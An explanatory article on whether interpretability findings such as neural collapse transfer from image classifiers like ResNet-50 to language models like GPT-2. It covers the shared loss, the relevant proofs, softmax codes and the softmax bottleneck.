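# Transferring interpretability findings from image classifiers to sequence models

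## What image classifiers and language models are trained to do

Interpretability is the study of which properties of an input a trained neural network represents internally, and in what form. Many of its findings came first from image classifiers, networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Most of the field's attention has since moved to language models, which predict how a text continues, and researchers brought findings and tools from image classifiers with them. It is often unclear which of these still apply. Both kinds of network minimise the same loss function (the number that training drives down), which is a reason to expect findings to carry over, but almost everything else about their training differs.

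A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it, which are called the context. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the set of all tokens is the vocabulary. For each context, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A language model is therefore also a classifier, one that takes contexts instead of images as input and uses tokens as labels. It is the main example of a sequence model, a network that predicts some elements of a sequence from others.

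### The shared loss

Both networks end in the same way. Every layer except the last helps to turn the input $x$ into a vector $h(x)$ of $d$ numbers, the last-layer representation. The final linear layer then holds one vector $w_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. These vectors are the classifier weights (in a language model, people call this layer the unembedding). The inner product $w_k \cdot h(x)$ is the score of class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

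$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{w_j \cdot h(x)}}$$

The cross-entropy loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Training minimises its average over all $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

For an image classifier, $x_i$ is a picture and $y_i$ is its label. For a language model, $x_i$ is a context $z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}$ and $y_i$ is the next token $z_t$. The formula is otherwise the same, except that image classifiers usually add a constant to each score and many language models don't. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, writes out both cases and grants that they look identical at first glance. He objects to earlier work that carried results over because of this resemblance, since a picture has a single label but the same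 context can recur in a large body of text, followed by a different token each time.

A little calculus shows how the loss shapes the representation. The loss on an example falls fastest when $h(x)$ moves in the direction

$$w_y - \sum_k p_k(x)\, w_k,$$

that is, towards the weights of the correct class and away from the average of all the classifier weights, weighted by their current probabilities. This pull weakens as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, but it never quite vanishes. Training can therefore go on rearranging the representations long after the network has stopped making mistakes. If one context occurs with two different next tokens, the two pulls compete, and the loss is lowest where the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies of the two tokens.

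The training loss is $L$ computed on the training data. The training error is the share of training examples for which the network gives the highest probability to a wrong class. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on every training example has a training error of zero but a training loss of about 0.67 (with natural logarithms). An epoch is one full pass over the training data.

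Entropy measures how uncertain the correct answer remains once the input is known. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) gives an example from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over half of the sequences open with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in three-quarters of those. A model that has learned this perfectly gives the comma a probability of 0.75, and its top prediction is still wrong a quarter of the time. Its average loss at that point is at least $-0.75 \log 0.75 - 0.25 \log 0.25 \approx 0.56$, an entropy floor that no amount of training can lower. For a picture with a single label, the entropy is zero.

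The class mean of a label is the average last-layer representation of all training pictures with that label. For a language model, Wu and Papyan average over every position in the training text where a given token comes next, so the class mean of "dog" describes the contexts that precede "dog", not the word as an input. Geometric measurements usually subtract a global mean first. Averaging over examples gives the same global mean as averaging over classes when the classes are equally large, but tokens differ in frequency, and commas and words like "the" would dominate an average over examples. Wu and Papyan therefore give every token the same weight.

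### ResNet-50 and GPT-2

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, is a typical image classifier. It is usually trained on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) gives a widely used training recipe that runs for 90 epochs and reaches an error of 23.6% on new pictures. The training error in the table below comes from a longer run of 146 epochs in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020).

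GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Interpretability researchers often use it because it is small by present standards. The vocabulary and dimensions are those that *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) gives for the smallest version. OpenAI did not release the training text, so the other figures come from reproductions. OpenWebText, a public imitation of that text, contains 9,035,582,198 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *openwebtext dataset* notes. The configuration file in Hugging Face's *train gpt2* sets a run of 300 billion tokens on it, or about 33 passes. Willison's blog entry *28th May 2024* (2024) describes another reproduction that made one pass over 10 billion tokens from a different collection.

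| | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | GPT-2, smallest version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 1,000 | 50,257 |
| Dimensions of the last-layer representation | 2,048 | 768 |
| Training examples per class | 732 to 1,300 | about 180,000 on average, very unequal |
| Passes over the data | 90 to 146 | about 33 in one reproduction, 1 in another |
| Final training error | about 6.4% | far above zero; loss about 2.85 |

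The 6.4% training error in the bottom row amounts to roughly 82,000 ImageNet pictures, although people often describe image classifiers as making no errors on their training data. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained further. They used 600 pictures per class for 300 epochs, without the random crops and flips that normally vary the pictures between passes, and treated the terminal phase as beginning at 99.6% training accuracy. They present training past zero error as standard practice today, which may be fair for small datasets, but ordinary ImageNet training stops short of it. The best-known geometric finding therefore comes from a classifier trained in a rather unusual way. That finding is neural collapse, in which all examples of a class end up with one shared representation.

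For language models, researchers usually report the loss rather than the error. A loss of 2.85 corresponds to an even choice among about 17 tokens, compared with all 50,257 before training. This loss does not mean the model is poor. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people were consistently worse at predicting the next token in OpenWebText than GPT-2-large, a larger model in the same family.

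### Five structural differences

- GPT-2 has about 65 classes for every dimension of its last-layer representation, while ResNet-50 has about two dimensions for every class.
- The largest ImageNet class has less than twice as many pictures as the smallest, while token counts in TinyStories average 16,000 with a standard deviation of over 32,000 (word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a few words account for much of any text).
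- Several tokens can correctly follow one context: Thrampoulidis gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother" might complete.
- Most practical language models make no more than a few passes over their training text, as Wu and Papyan point out, and stop long before the training error comes anywhere near zero.
- A language model makes a prediction at every position, so a stretch of 1,024 tokens gives GPT-2 about a thousand training examples where a picture gives ResNet-50 one.

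The two networks differ more in how far training reduces the loss than in the number of passes over the data. The reproduction makes 33 passes, which is not so far from 90, and still ends with a high loss. Radford and colleagues also report that all their models still underfit the training text.

Whether an input has one correct answer or several depends partly on what the dataset records. ImageNet photographs can show several objects, but each has one correct label because the organisers recorded only one and chose the 1,000 classes so that none contains another. Long contexts in language data hardly ever repeat word for word. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) therefore argue that most of the training signal in long-context models consists of contexts with exactly one recorded continuation, much like pictures with labels. Two years earlier, Thrampoulidis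 had called that case essentially improbable. Both views can be partly right, since a sentence may have many good continuations in English but only one in the training set.

A language model predicts the next token at every position, and this matters most for the layers before the last. In a transformer such as GPT-2, the model uses the intermediate vector at each position to predict the next token there and to compute the vectors at later positions. An image classifier uses its intermediate vectors to produce only one answer per image. The earlier layers of the two networks may therefore differ even where their last layers look alike.

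### Data, architecture and objective

ResNet-50 and GPT-2 differ in three respects at once. The data are pixels in one case and text in the other. The architecture is a convolutional network in one case, which applies the same small filters all over the picture and finally averages the results into a single vector. In the other it is a transformer, which keeps one vector per token and lets each position draw on earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. And the training objective differs: the formula is the same, but the targets that go into it are not. (Class frequencies sit awkwardly in this scheme. They are a fact about the text, but they act on the network through the loss.)

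With three changes at once, it is easy to attribute a difference to the wrong one. For example, the class means of a well-trained image classifier are equally spaced, but GPT-2's cannot be. GPT-2 has 50,257 class means in 768 dimensions, where at most 769 points can lie at equal distances from one another. The same limit would apply to any network with that many classes and dimensions, including a convolutional one trained on photographs. A researcher who finds that GPT-2's class means are not equally spaced therefore cannot conclude from this that transformers organise information differently.

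The remedy is to change one thing at a time. Vision transformers, for example, classify pictures with the architecture used in language models. Zhao and colleagues instead kept that architecture and simplified the data, training transformers on small artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs consists of three tokens (an identifying number, a shade of colour and a variety of shape), and each has exactly one of eight labels, such as "red circle". With enough capacity and up to 10,000 epochs of training, the representations moved towards the same equal spacing as in image classifiers. This shows that the transformer architecture does not prevent such spacing. But the set-up had few classes, no ambiguity and only one prediction per sequence, so it does not show which of the complications it left out matters in a real language model.

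Theory points the same way. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) places no restriction on the network that computes the representation and derives the geometry from which tokens follow which contexts. It therefore assumes that the architecture is irrelevant, which is weaker support than finding it irrelevant. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers the case where every context has one next token and the contexts are spread evenly over the vocabulary. In that case, next-token prediction parallels ordinary balanced classification. If that is right, next-token prediction explains very little by itself, and the statistics of the targets are the more likely explanation.

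The training objective can strongly affect a network's representations even when the data and architecture stay fixed. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* compares copies of one image classifier, Inception v3, trained on ImageNet with nine different losses or regularisers. Replacing softmax cross-entropy with squared error lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 78.6% to 77.7%. But when a new linear classifier was trained on the frozen network's last-layer representations to tell car models apart, its accuracy was 64.4% with softmax cross-entropy and 18.8% with squared error. The choice of loss changed the representations only in the later layers. So a finding about early layers is more likely to hold when the objective changes than one about the last layer, at least among image classifiers.

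### Geometry, features and methods

"The finding transfers" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

Geometric claims are about lengths, angles and distances, such as the claim that the class means are equally long or that the classifier weights point the same way as the class means. Because these claims are not about pixels or words, researchers can test them on any network with a final linear layer, once they define what counts as a class. Whether the claims hold depends on conditions like the five differences above.

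A claim about features is a claim that the network represents a particular property of its input, perhaps with a single unit that responds to curves or to dogs' heads. The data matter much more for this kind of claim. Text contains no curves, so a curve detector cannot transfer literally, and people hope instead to transfer something more general, such as the claim that networks represent properties as directions in their vector spaces. The risk is that people respond to each failure by making the claim vaguer, until no result could count against it.

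A method can transfer from images to text even if every finding it produced on images is false of text. For example, representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, measures the similarity between the network's representations of every pair of inputs and correlates these similarities with the ones a hypothesis predicts. Zhao and colleagues used it on their transformers, and it would work equally well on ResNet-50. Other methods rely on the fact that a small change to an image's pixels gives another image, whereas there is no token halfway between "dog" and "cat". A method can also assume a particular geometry. Sorting inputs by the nearest class mean reproduces a network's decisions when the representations of each class cluster tightly around that mean, as they do after neural collapse. On a network without such clusters, the method still assigns every input to a class,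 but the assignments may have little to do with what the network computes.

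## Neural collapse in image classifiers and the conditions it needs

In neural collapse, the representations of each class shrink towards a single point, and these points end up equally far apart. There is now a fairly complete mathematical explanation of this pattern in a simplified model, and it matters for language models because it shows which conditions the pattern depends on. (Model collapse, where generative models deteriorate after training on their own output, is something else, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out.)

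### The four properties

Let $h_{k,i}$ be the last-layer representation of the $i$-th training picture of class $k$, let $\mu_k$ be the class mean and let $\mu_G$ be the global mean. Papyan and colleagues describe four trends, usually called NC1 to NC4:

- NC1: the representations of each class shrink onto their class mean, so that $\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k,i}(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)^\top \to 0$.
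- NC2: the centred class means become equally long, $\|\mu_k-\mu_G\| - \|\mu_j-\mu_G\| \to 0$, and the cosine between any two of them approaches $-\frac{1}{K-1}$.
- NC3: the classifier weights line up with the centred class means, $\frac{w_k}{\|W\|} - \frac{\mu_k-\mu_G}{\|M\|} \to 0$, where $\|W\|$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all the $w_k$, and $\|M\|$ is the same for the centred class means.
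- NC4: the network's decision approaches a choice of the nearest class mean, $\arg\max_k\,(w_k\cdot h+b_k) \to \arg\min_k \|h-\mu_k\|$, where $b_k$ is the constant that image classifiers add to each score.

Papyan and colleagues proved that if the representations satisfy NC1 and NC2, the best linear layer on top of them also satisfies NC3 and NC4. "Best" can mean either the least squared error or the widest margin between classes. Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the widest-margin layer when the representations are held fixed.

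The arrangement in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. With three classes, it is three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-\frac12, \frac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\frac12, -\frac{\sqrt3}{2})$. They add up to zero, and each pair has a cosine of $-\frac12$. With four classes, the vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron and the cosine is $-\frac13$. A simplex ETF has the widest equal spacing possible. If $K$ unit vectors all have the same pairwise cosine $c$, the squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)c$. This cannot be negative, so $c$ is at least $-\frac{1}{K-1}$.

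For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the cosine is $-\frac{1}{999}$, or about $-0.001$, which is an angle of 90.06 degrees, so the class means are nearly perpendicular. This alone is not very surprising, because 1,000 random directions in 2,048 dimensions would typically have cosines within a few hundredths of zero. It is more surprising that NC2 holds for every pair, so the means for two breeds of terrier are as far apart as the means for a terrier and a teapot.

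### The experiments of 2020

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets: small pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and clothes (FashionMNIST), and the photograph collections CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and ImageNet. Where classes differed in size, they discarded pictures to make them equal. They tried 25 learning rates for each combination of network and dataset (10 for ImageNet), 480 training runs in all. For each combination they kept the run with the lowest final test error, so the results describe 21 networks.

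For the six smaller datasets, the team trained each network for 350 epochs and counted it as having reached zero error once it classified 99.9% of its training images correctly. They did not require 100% because some of the datasets contain mislabelled images that can prevent a perfect score.

All the measurements moved in the predicted direction. The class means became more equal in length, as did the classifier weights, and the cosines approached $-\frac{1}{K-1}$. The distance between the rescaled weights and class means fell. The team tracked NC1 with the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them, so that a network could not score well merely by shrinking all its representations. This ratio kept falling well after the training error had reached zero. The share of test images for which the network's prediction differed from the class with the nearest mean also fell towards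 zero. None of the networks collapsed completely. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) rightly stresses that collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the training error reaches zero.

Papyan and colleagues also present collapse as beneficial, but their evidence for this is weaker. Test accuracy rose between the first epoch at zero training error and the last in 18 of the 21 networks, but the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet, where the ResNet fell from 65.4% to 64.5% and the DenseNet from 65.0% to 62.4%. The most collapsed ImageNet classifiers in the study were not especially accurate. Standard training brings a much shallower ResNet to about 76%, but it also uses the full training set and varies the images between epochs, so collapse itself probably doesn't explain the gap.

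### Why the minimum is a simplex ETF

Papyan and colleagues gave the first explanation of neural collapse in the paper that reported it. They assumed that every representation is its class mean plus a little random noise, limited the length of the class means, and showed that the simplex ETF is the arrangement that leads to the fewest errors as the noise vanishes. But this explanation assumes NC1, and it finds the arrangement that minimises errors, whereas real training minimises cross-entropy.

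In *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), Mixon, Parshall and Pi proposed a model that removes the first of these gaps. Their unconstrained features model drops every layer except the last and treats the representations $h_{k,i}$ as free variables, optimised together with the classifier weights. The justification is that a large enough network can give any training image any representation.

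Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, combined this model with cross-entropy and weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is standard in practice. With $n$ pictures in each of $K$ classes, and leaving out the constants $b_k$, which do not change the result, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq k}e^{(w_j-w_k)\cdot h_{k,i}}\Big)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|^2,$$

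where $\|H\|^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the representations. The proof finds a lower bound for this quantity and then asks when the bound is reached. The sketch below takes a shortcut from Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, who treat the case where all vectors have length one.

1. For a picture of class $k$, let the margin $m$ be the score of the right class minus the average score of the wrong ones. The exponential function is convex, so the loss on this picture is at least $\log(1+(K-1)e^{-m})$. The two are equal only if all the wrong classes have the same score.
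2. This expression is itself convex in $m$. The average loss is therefore at least its value at the average margin $\bar m$, with equality only if every picture has the same margin.
3. Let $\bar w$ be the average of the classifier weights. Then
$$\bar m=\frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{k,i}(w_k-\bar w)\cdot h_{k,i}\;\le\;\frac{\|W\|\,\|H\|}{\sqrt{n}\,(K-1)}.$$
The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz: for given lengths, an inner product is largest when the vectors point the same way. Equality requires that $\bar w=0$ and that every $h_{k,i}$ is the same positive multiple of $w_k$.
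4. Longer vectors allow a wider margin but cost more. The penalty is at least $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\,\|W\|\,\|H\|$, so the whole lower bound depends only on the product $\|W\|\,\|H\|$, and it has its minimum at a finite value. (If weight decay is too strong, that value is zero and the network learns nothing.)
5. A solution that reaches the bound must satisfy all these equalities at once. All representations of class $k$ are then the same multiple of $w_k$, which gives NC1 and NC3. Since the wrong classes have equal scores, $w_k$ has the same inner product with every other $w_j$, and by symmetry this is one number $a$ for all pairs. The weights sum to zero, so $\|w_k\|^2+(K-1)a=0$. All the weights are thus equally long and their cosines are $-\frac{1}{K-1}$, which is NC2. With equal lengths, the class with the highest score is also the one with the nearest mean, which is NC4.
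6. It remains to check that such vectors exist. In $d$ dimensions they do if $K\le d+1$.

Zhu and colleagues proved that when the feature dimension $d$ exceeds the number of classes $K$, every point where the gradient vanishes, other than the neural collapse minimum, has a direction in which the loss curves downwards. Gradient descent from a random start therefore almost surely escapes these other points. In their experiments, an 18-layer ResNet showed neural collapse on MNIST and CIFAR10 with three different optimisers. They also fixed the classifier weights as a simplex equiangular tight frame from the start and reduced $d$ to $K$, which cut memory use by over 20% without hurting test accuracy.

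The formula does not include the pictures, so the model has no measure of how alike two inputs are. Swapping the labels of half the cats with those of half the lorries would not change the minimum. Large networks behave in much the same way. When Zhu and colleagues trained networks on randomly generated labels, the networks still collapsed, so collapse on the training data is not evidence that a network has learned anything sensible about its inputs. The model also cannot explain why some networks do better than others on new pictures, because it does not include a network to compute a new picture's representation.

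### Where the argument uses each premise

The 2020 experiments met the assumptions of this argument, partly by design. Language models violate most of them, so it helps to know which step of the argument depends on which assumption.

- There are at most $d+1$ classes. Only the last step uses this. With more classes the lower bound is still valid, but no arrangement reaches it, and the true minimum has some other shape. (As the number of classes grows without limit, the best arrangement spreads evenly over a sphere, as Lu and Steinerberger proved.)
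- The classes are balanced. The bound on the average margin relies on each $w_k$ appearing equally often in the sum. If some classes have more pictures, a given amount of length buys more average margin when it goes to them, and equal lengths are no longer optimal. In extreme cases the weights of the rare classes merge, which is known as minority collapse.
- The labels are free of noise. More precisely, no input occurs with two different labels. Equality in Cauchy–Schwarz requires $h_{k,i}$ to point along the weights of its own class, and a single representation cannot point along two of them. Wrong labels do no harm if each input has only one, as the experiment with random labels shows.
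- Training continues beyond zero error. Zero error itself appears nowhere in the proof, which is about the minimum of the loss and does not describe the path to it. The equalities hold only at the minimum, and a network can classify every training picture correctly while still far from it.
- The representations are free to move. The proof needs this when it sets every $h_{k,i}$ to a multiple of $w_k$ regardless of what the picture shows. A network too small to separate similar pictures cannot do that.

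Neural collapse also requires a limit on the lengths of the vectors. Without weight decay or a fixed length, doubling all the weights of a network that makes no errors always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. In practice, weight decay acts on the network's weights rather than directly on its representations. Zhu and colleagues argue that this difference is harmless because small weights also keep the representations short, and the two versions gave similar results in their experiments.

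### Proofs for real architectures

The premise that representations move freely is the hardest to defend, because in a real network they all depend on the same weights, so a change that helps one image also shifts the representations of others. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) dropped this premise for a three-layer network trained with squared error. They worked in the mean-field limit, where the first layer has infinitely many neurons, described by a probability distribution. They showed that wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, each representation is a fixed matrix applied to the image's label, plus a small error, which gives NC1. They also proved that training reaches such a point. Their result does not cover the equal spacing of NC2. The error term also grows with the remaining loss, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee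 for a model whose loss cannot come near zero.

*Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) gives the strongest result so far. It covers cross-entropy and squared error, and it analyses the whole network from input to loss. In both ResNets and transformers, each block adds a correction to the current representation. The paper proves that as the number of blocks $L$ grows, every global minimum of the regularised loss comes arbitrarily close to full collapse, with the distance shrinking roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$.

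Adding depth reduces the weight-decay penalty for moving representations. For example, a one-dimensional network can turn $1$ into $e^a$ using $L$ blocks that each multiply by about $1+a/L$. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is $L\cdot(a/L)^2=a^2/L$, and this vanishes as $L$ grows. A deep enough network can therefore place its representations almost anywhere with almost no penalty, as the unconstrained features model assumes. In the full proof, successive groups of blocks each move one training example along its own path towards its target while leaving all the others in place. For a transformer, the first block must also give every distinct context a distinct representation. Because the construction handles examples one at a time, it needs an enormous number of blocks for a large dataset, though a trained network might well need fewer.

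The result assumes that the classes are balanced, that there are at least as many dimensions as classes, and that identical contexts always have the same label. The network must normalise its representations and be trained with weight decay. The result holds only for the global minimum, which training may not reach. It also assumes that each block has a single linear layer besides attention, whereas GPT-2 and most other transformers have two. For two layers, the proof requires weight decay to fade as depth grows, everywhere except in the last layer. With constant weight decay the result itself can fail, and Súkeník and colleagues describe a dataset on which the minimum does not collapse.

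Their experiments used networks of 2 to 34 blocks, trained for 5,000 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR10 and a set of film reviews. Collapse generally increased with depth, as predicted. The film review task is to label whole reviews as positive or negative, so it resembles image classification far more than next-token prediction. Training the language networks was unstable, and the reported results include only the runs that converged.

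For language models, the theorem shows that the transformer architecture does not prevent collapse. The step from the whole network to the unconstrained features model also works for any continuous loss, even if the minimum is not a simplex ETF. A theorist can therefore work out the best arrangement for ambiguous contexts or unequal token frequencies in the simplified model, and then infer that a very deep transformer at its global minimum would come close to that arrangement.

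The theorem gives no reason to expect neural collapse in a language model. Súkeník and colleagues say they do not expect it in language pretraining, where one context can have many continuations. GPT-2 also violates the assumptions about the number and balance of classes, and its smallest version has only 12 blocks.

### What a collapsed last layer would keep

Collapse matters to interpretability researchers because it would leave very little to find in the last layer. If NC1 held exactly, the last-layer representation of a training picture would depend only on its label, and no method could recover a dog's pose, the lighting or the grass behind the dog from it. Zhu and colleagues connect this to the information bottleneck hypothesis, which holds that networks keep only as much information about the input as they need to predict the label. NC2 would also remove the similarities between classes,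 so a researcher who finds "husky" close to "malamute" in the last layer is measuring how far the network is from full collapse.

In practice, small differences remain within a class, and a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a representation, can amplify them if they are consistent. NC1 also describes only the training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR10 and found that the representations of test images did not collapse in the same way. In several settings, more collapse on the training data went with worse accuracy on new images, or with worse performance when they reused the representations for another task. The second result makes sense if collapse discards information the new task needs.

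The review *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* casts even more doubt on full collapse. It says that full collapse would make the geometry within each class irrelevant, but reports that inspection of deep networks, and of the part of the visual cortex that recognises objects, does not support it. This need not contradict the 2020 experiments, since ordinary training often stops long before a classifier has collapsed.

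## More classes than dimensions

A simplex ETF fits at most $d+1$ classes into $d$ dimensions, and GPT-2 has 50,257 classes in 768 dimensions. Its tokens therefore cannot be equally spaced, even if the other premises of the argument for neural collapse hold, so that classes are equally frequent and every input has one correct label. But the tokens have more room than one would expect from comparing the number of classes with the number of dimensions.

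### How far apart 50,257 tokens can be

The cosines between all pairs of $K$ unit vectors form a $K \times K$ matrix $G$. For a simplex ETF, $G$ has 1 on the diagonal and $-\frac{1}{K-1}$ everywhere else, so its rank is $K-1$. The rank of $G$ can't exceed the dimension of the vectors, so a simplex ETF of GPT-2's tokens would need at least 50,256 dimensions.

The same matrix shows how close to perpendicular the vectors can be. Its eigenvalues are never negative, they add up to $K$ (the sum of the diagonal), and at most $d$ of them differ from zero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least $K^2/d$. This sum equals the sum of all the squared entries of $G$. Subtracting the $K$ ones on the diagonal and dividing by the $K(K-1)$ remaining entries gives a lower limit on the average squared cosine. The largest cosine cannot be below that average, which gives the Welch bound:

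$$\max_{j\neq k}|\cos(w_j,w_k)|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{K-d}{d\,(K-1)}}=\sqrt{\frac{49{,}489}{768\times 50{,}256}}\approx 0.036$$

A cosine of 0.036 is an angle of about 88 degrees. Random directions in 768 dimensions also typically have a cosine of this size, but the largest cosine among their 1.3 billion pairs would be around 0.22, or 77 degrees.

The Welch bound is not quite the right measure for a classifier, because it treats cosines of $-1$ and $+1$ as equally bad. A wrong token whose weights point away from the representation gets a very low score, which reduces the loss, so only positive cosines are a problem.

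### Softmax codes and hyperspherical uniformity

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, define a replacement for the simplex. Fix the lengths of all classifier weights and representations at one. For a picture of class $k$, the best representation is the one that puts the score of class $k$ furthest above its closest rival. The widest margin it can reach equals the distance from $w_k$ to the convex hull of the other weights, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. A softmax code is an arrangement that makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible:

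$$\max_{\|w_1\|=\dots=\|w_K\|=1}\;\min_k\;\operatorname{dist}\big(w_k,\operatorname{conv}\{w_j: j\neq k\}\big)$$

Up to $d+1$ classes, the softmax code is the simplex ETF, and the distance is $\frac{K}{K-1}$, slightly above 1. From $d+2$ to $2d$ classes, the best distance is exactly 1, which can be reached by putting the classes at the corners of a cross-polytope, which has two opposite points on each axis (in three dimensions, an octahedron). In two dimensions, the softmax code is always a regular polygon. There is no general formula for the other cases.

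Having 65 classes per dimension reduces GPT-2's margin surprisingly little. If the largest cosine is 0.22, every token has a margin of at least $1-0.22=0.78$, so even random directions keep more than three-quarters of a simplex ETF's margin. Jiang and colleagues show more generally that the dimension needed for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes.

Generalised neural collapse describes what should happen to the whole last layer. It keeps NC1 (shrinking) and NC3 (alignment) but replaces the simplex ETF of NC2 with a softmax code. The derivation uses the unconstrained features model with a low temperature. The temperature is the number that divides the scores before the softmax. When it is very low, the example with the narrowest margin dominates the loss, so minimising the loss makes the worst-case margin as wide as possible. The proof covers the softmax code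 in full, but it covers shrinking only for classes that attain the smallest distance, since features in any other class have room to move. Alignment between means and weights remains a conjecture outside special cases such as two dimensions.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap*, propose a different replacement, hyperspherical uniformity. They hypothesise that the class means spread over the sphere like equal electric charges, minimising a sum of pairwise repulsions. This also gives the simplex for up to $d+1$ classes and the cross-polytope for $2d$, and it approaches an even covering of the sphere as the number of classes grows. In their experiment with ten handwritten digits in two dimensions, the repulsion fell close to its theoretical minimum. In higher dimensions, randomly initialised classifier weights are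 already spread almost evenly, so low repulsion after training may be left over from initialisation.

Liu and colleagues assume training with weight decay, but Jiang and colleagues object that this does not space the class means evenly when there are many classes. With 30 classes in two dimensions, weight decay produced class means of unequal length and uneven spacing, while fixing the lengths produced an even circle. The unconstrained features model behaved the same way, so limited network capacity was not the cause. GPT-2 normalises its representations but leaves the lengths of the token vectors free, so even with balanced data, the theory gives no firm reason to expect those vectors to be equally long or evenly spread.

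Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers with an artificially small last layer. The table compares how crowded they are.

| Study | Data | Classes | Dimensions | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | MNIST | 10 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR100 | 100 | 64 | 0.08 |
| Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR100 | 100 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 10 | 0.31 |
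| Jiang and colleagues | BUPT-CBFace-50 | 10,000 | 512 | 0.043 |
| none | GPT-2, smallest version | 50,257 | 768 | 0.036 |

A hundred classes in ten dimensions are far more crowded than GPT-2's tokens, although there are fewer classes per dimension. Only the face recognition dataset, with 50 pictures of each of 10,000 people, comes close to GPT-2's geometry. On that dataset too, all three properties moved towards the predicted values during training, and the weights came closer to a softmax code at lower temperatures. But all these datasets have balanced classes and one label per picture, so the number of classes is the only feature of language they test.

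Without equal spacing, similar classes can be neighbours. It therefore matters which class gets which corner in a softmax code, unlike in a simplex ETF. The unconstrained features model cannot predict the best assignment because it leaves out the input images. Jiang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet with a two-dimensional last layer on cars, cats, dogs and trucks. The softmax code is then a square, and in all five runs cats and dogs took adjacent corners. When the team fixed the weights so that cats and dogs were opposite each other, test accuracy was 89.95%, against 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two assignments. With six classes, a bad assignment lowered test accuracy by over five percentage points. So the similarities between classes that full collapse would erase in ResNet-50 could remain in GPT-2 even after full collapse, because some tokens have to be closer together than others.

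### The softmax bottleneck

Margins determine which token scores highest. A language model must also get the probabilities right, and a small last layer limits that more strictly. The scores of every token in every context, usually called logits, form a matrix with one row per context and one column per token. This matrix is the product of the representations ($N \times d$) and the classifier weights ($d \times K$), so its rank is at most $d$. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by at most one. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) showed that if the true log-probabilities have a rank above $d+1$, the model must get at least one context wrong, however powerful its other layers are. In GPT-2, fixing the odds of 768 tokens relative to a reference token will in general determine the odds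 of the other 49,488.

The true probabilities of English are unknown, so their rank can't be measured. Yang and colleagues argue that it is high because the next word depends on context in so many ways. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in international news but rarely in a textbook on American history. They removed the limit on rank by using a weighted average of several softmax outputs. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, this mixture lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. We can't attribute all of this solid gain to rank, because they also credit the mixture's built-in assumption that the next word depends on a hidden choice such as the topic.

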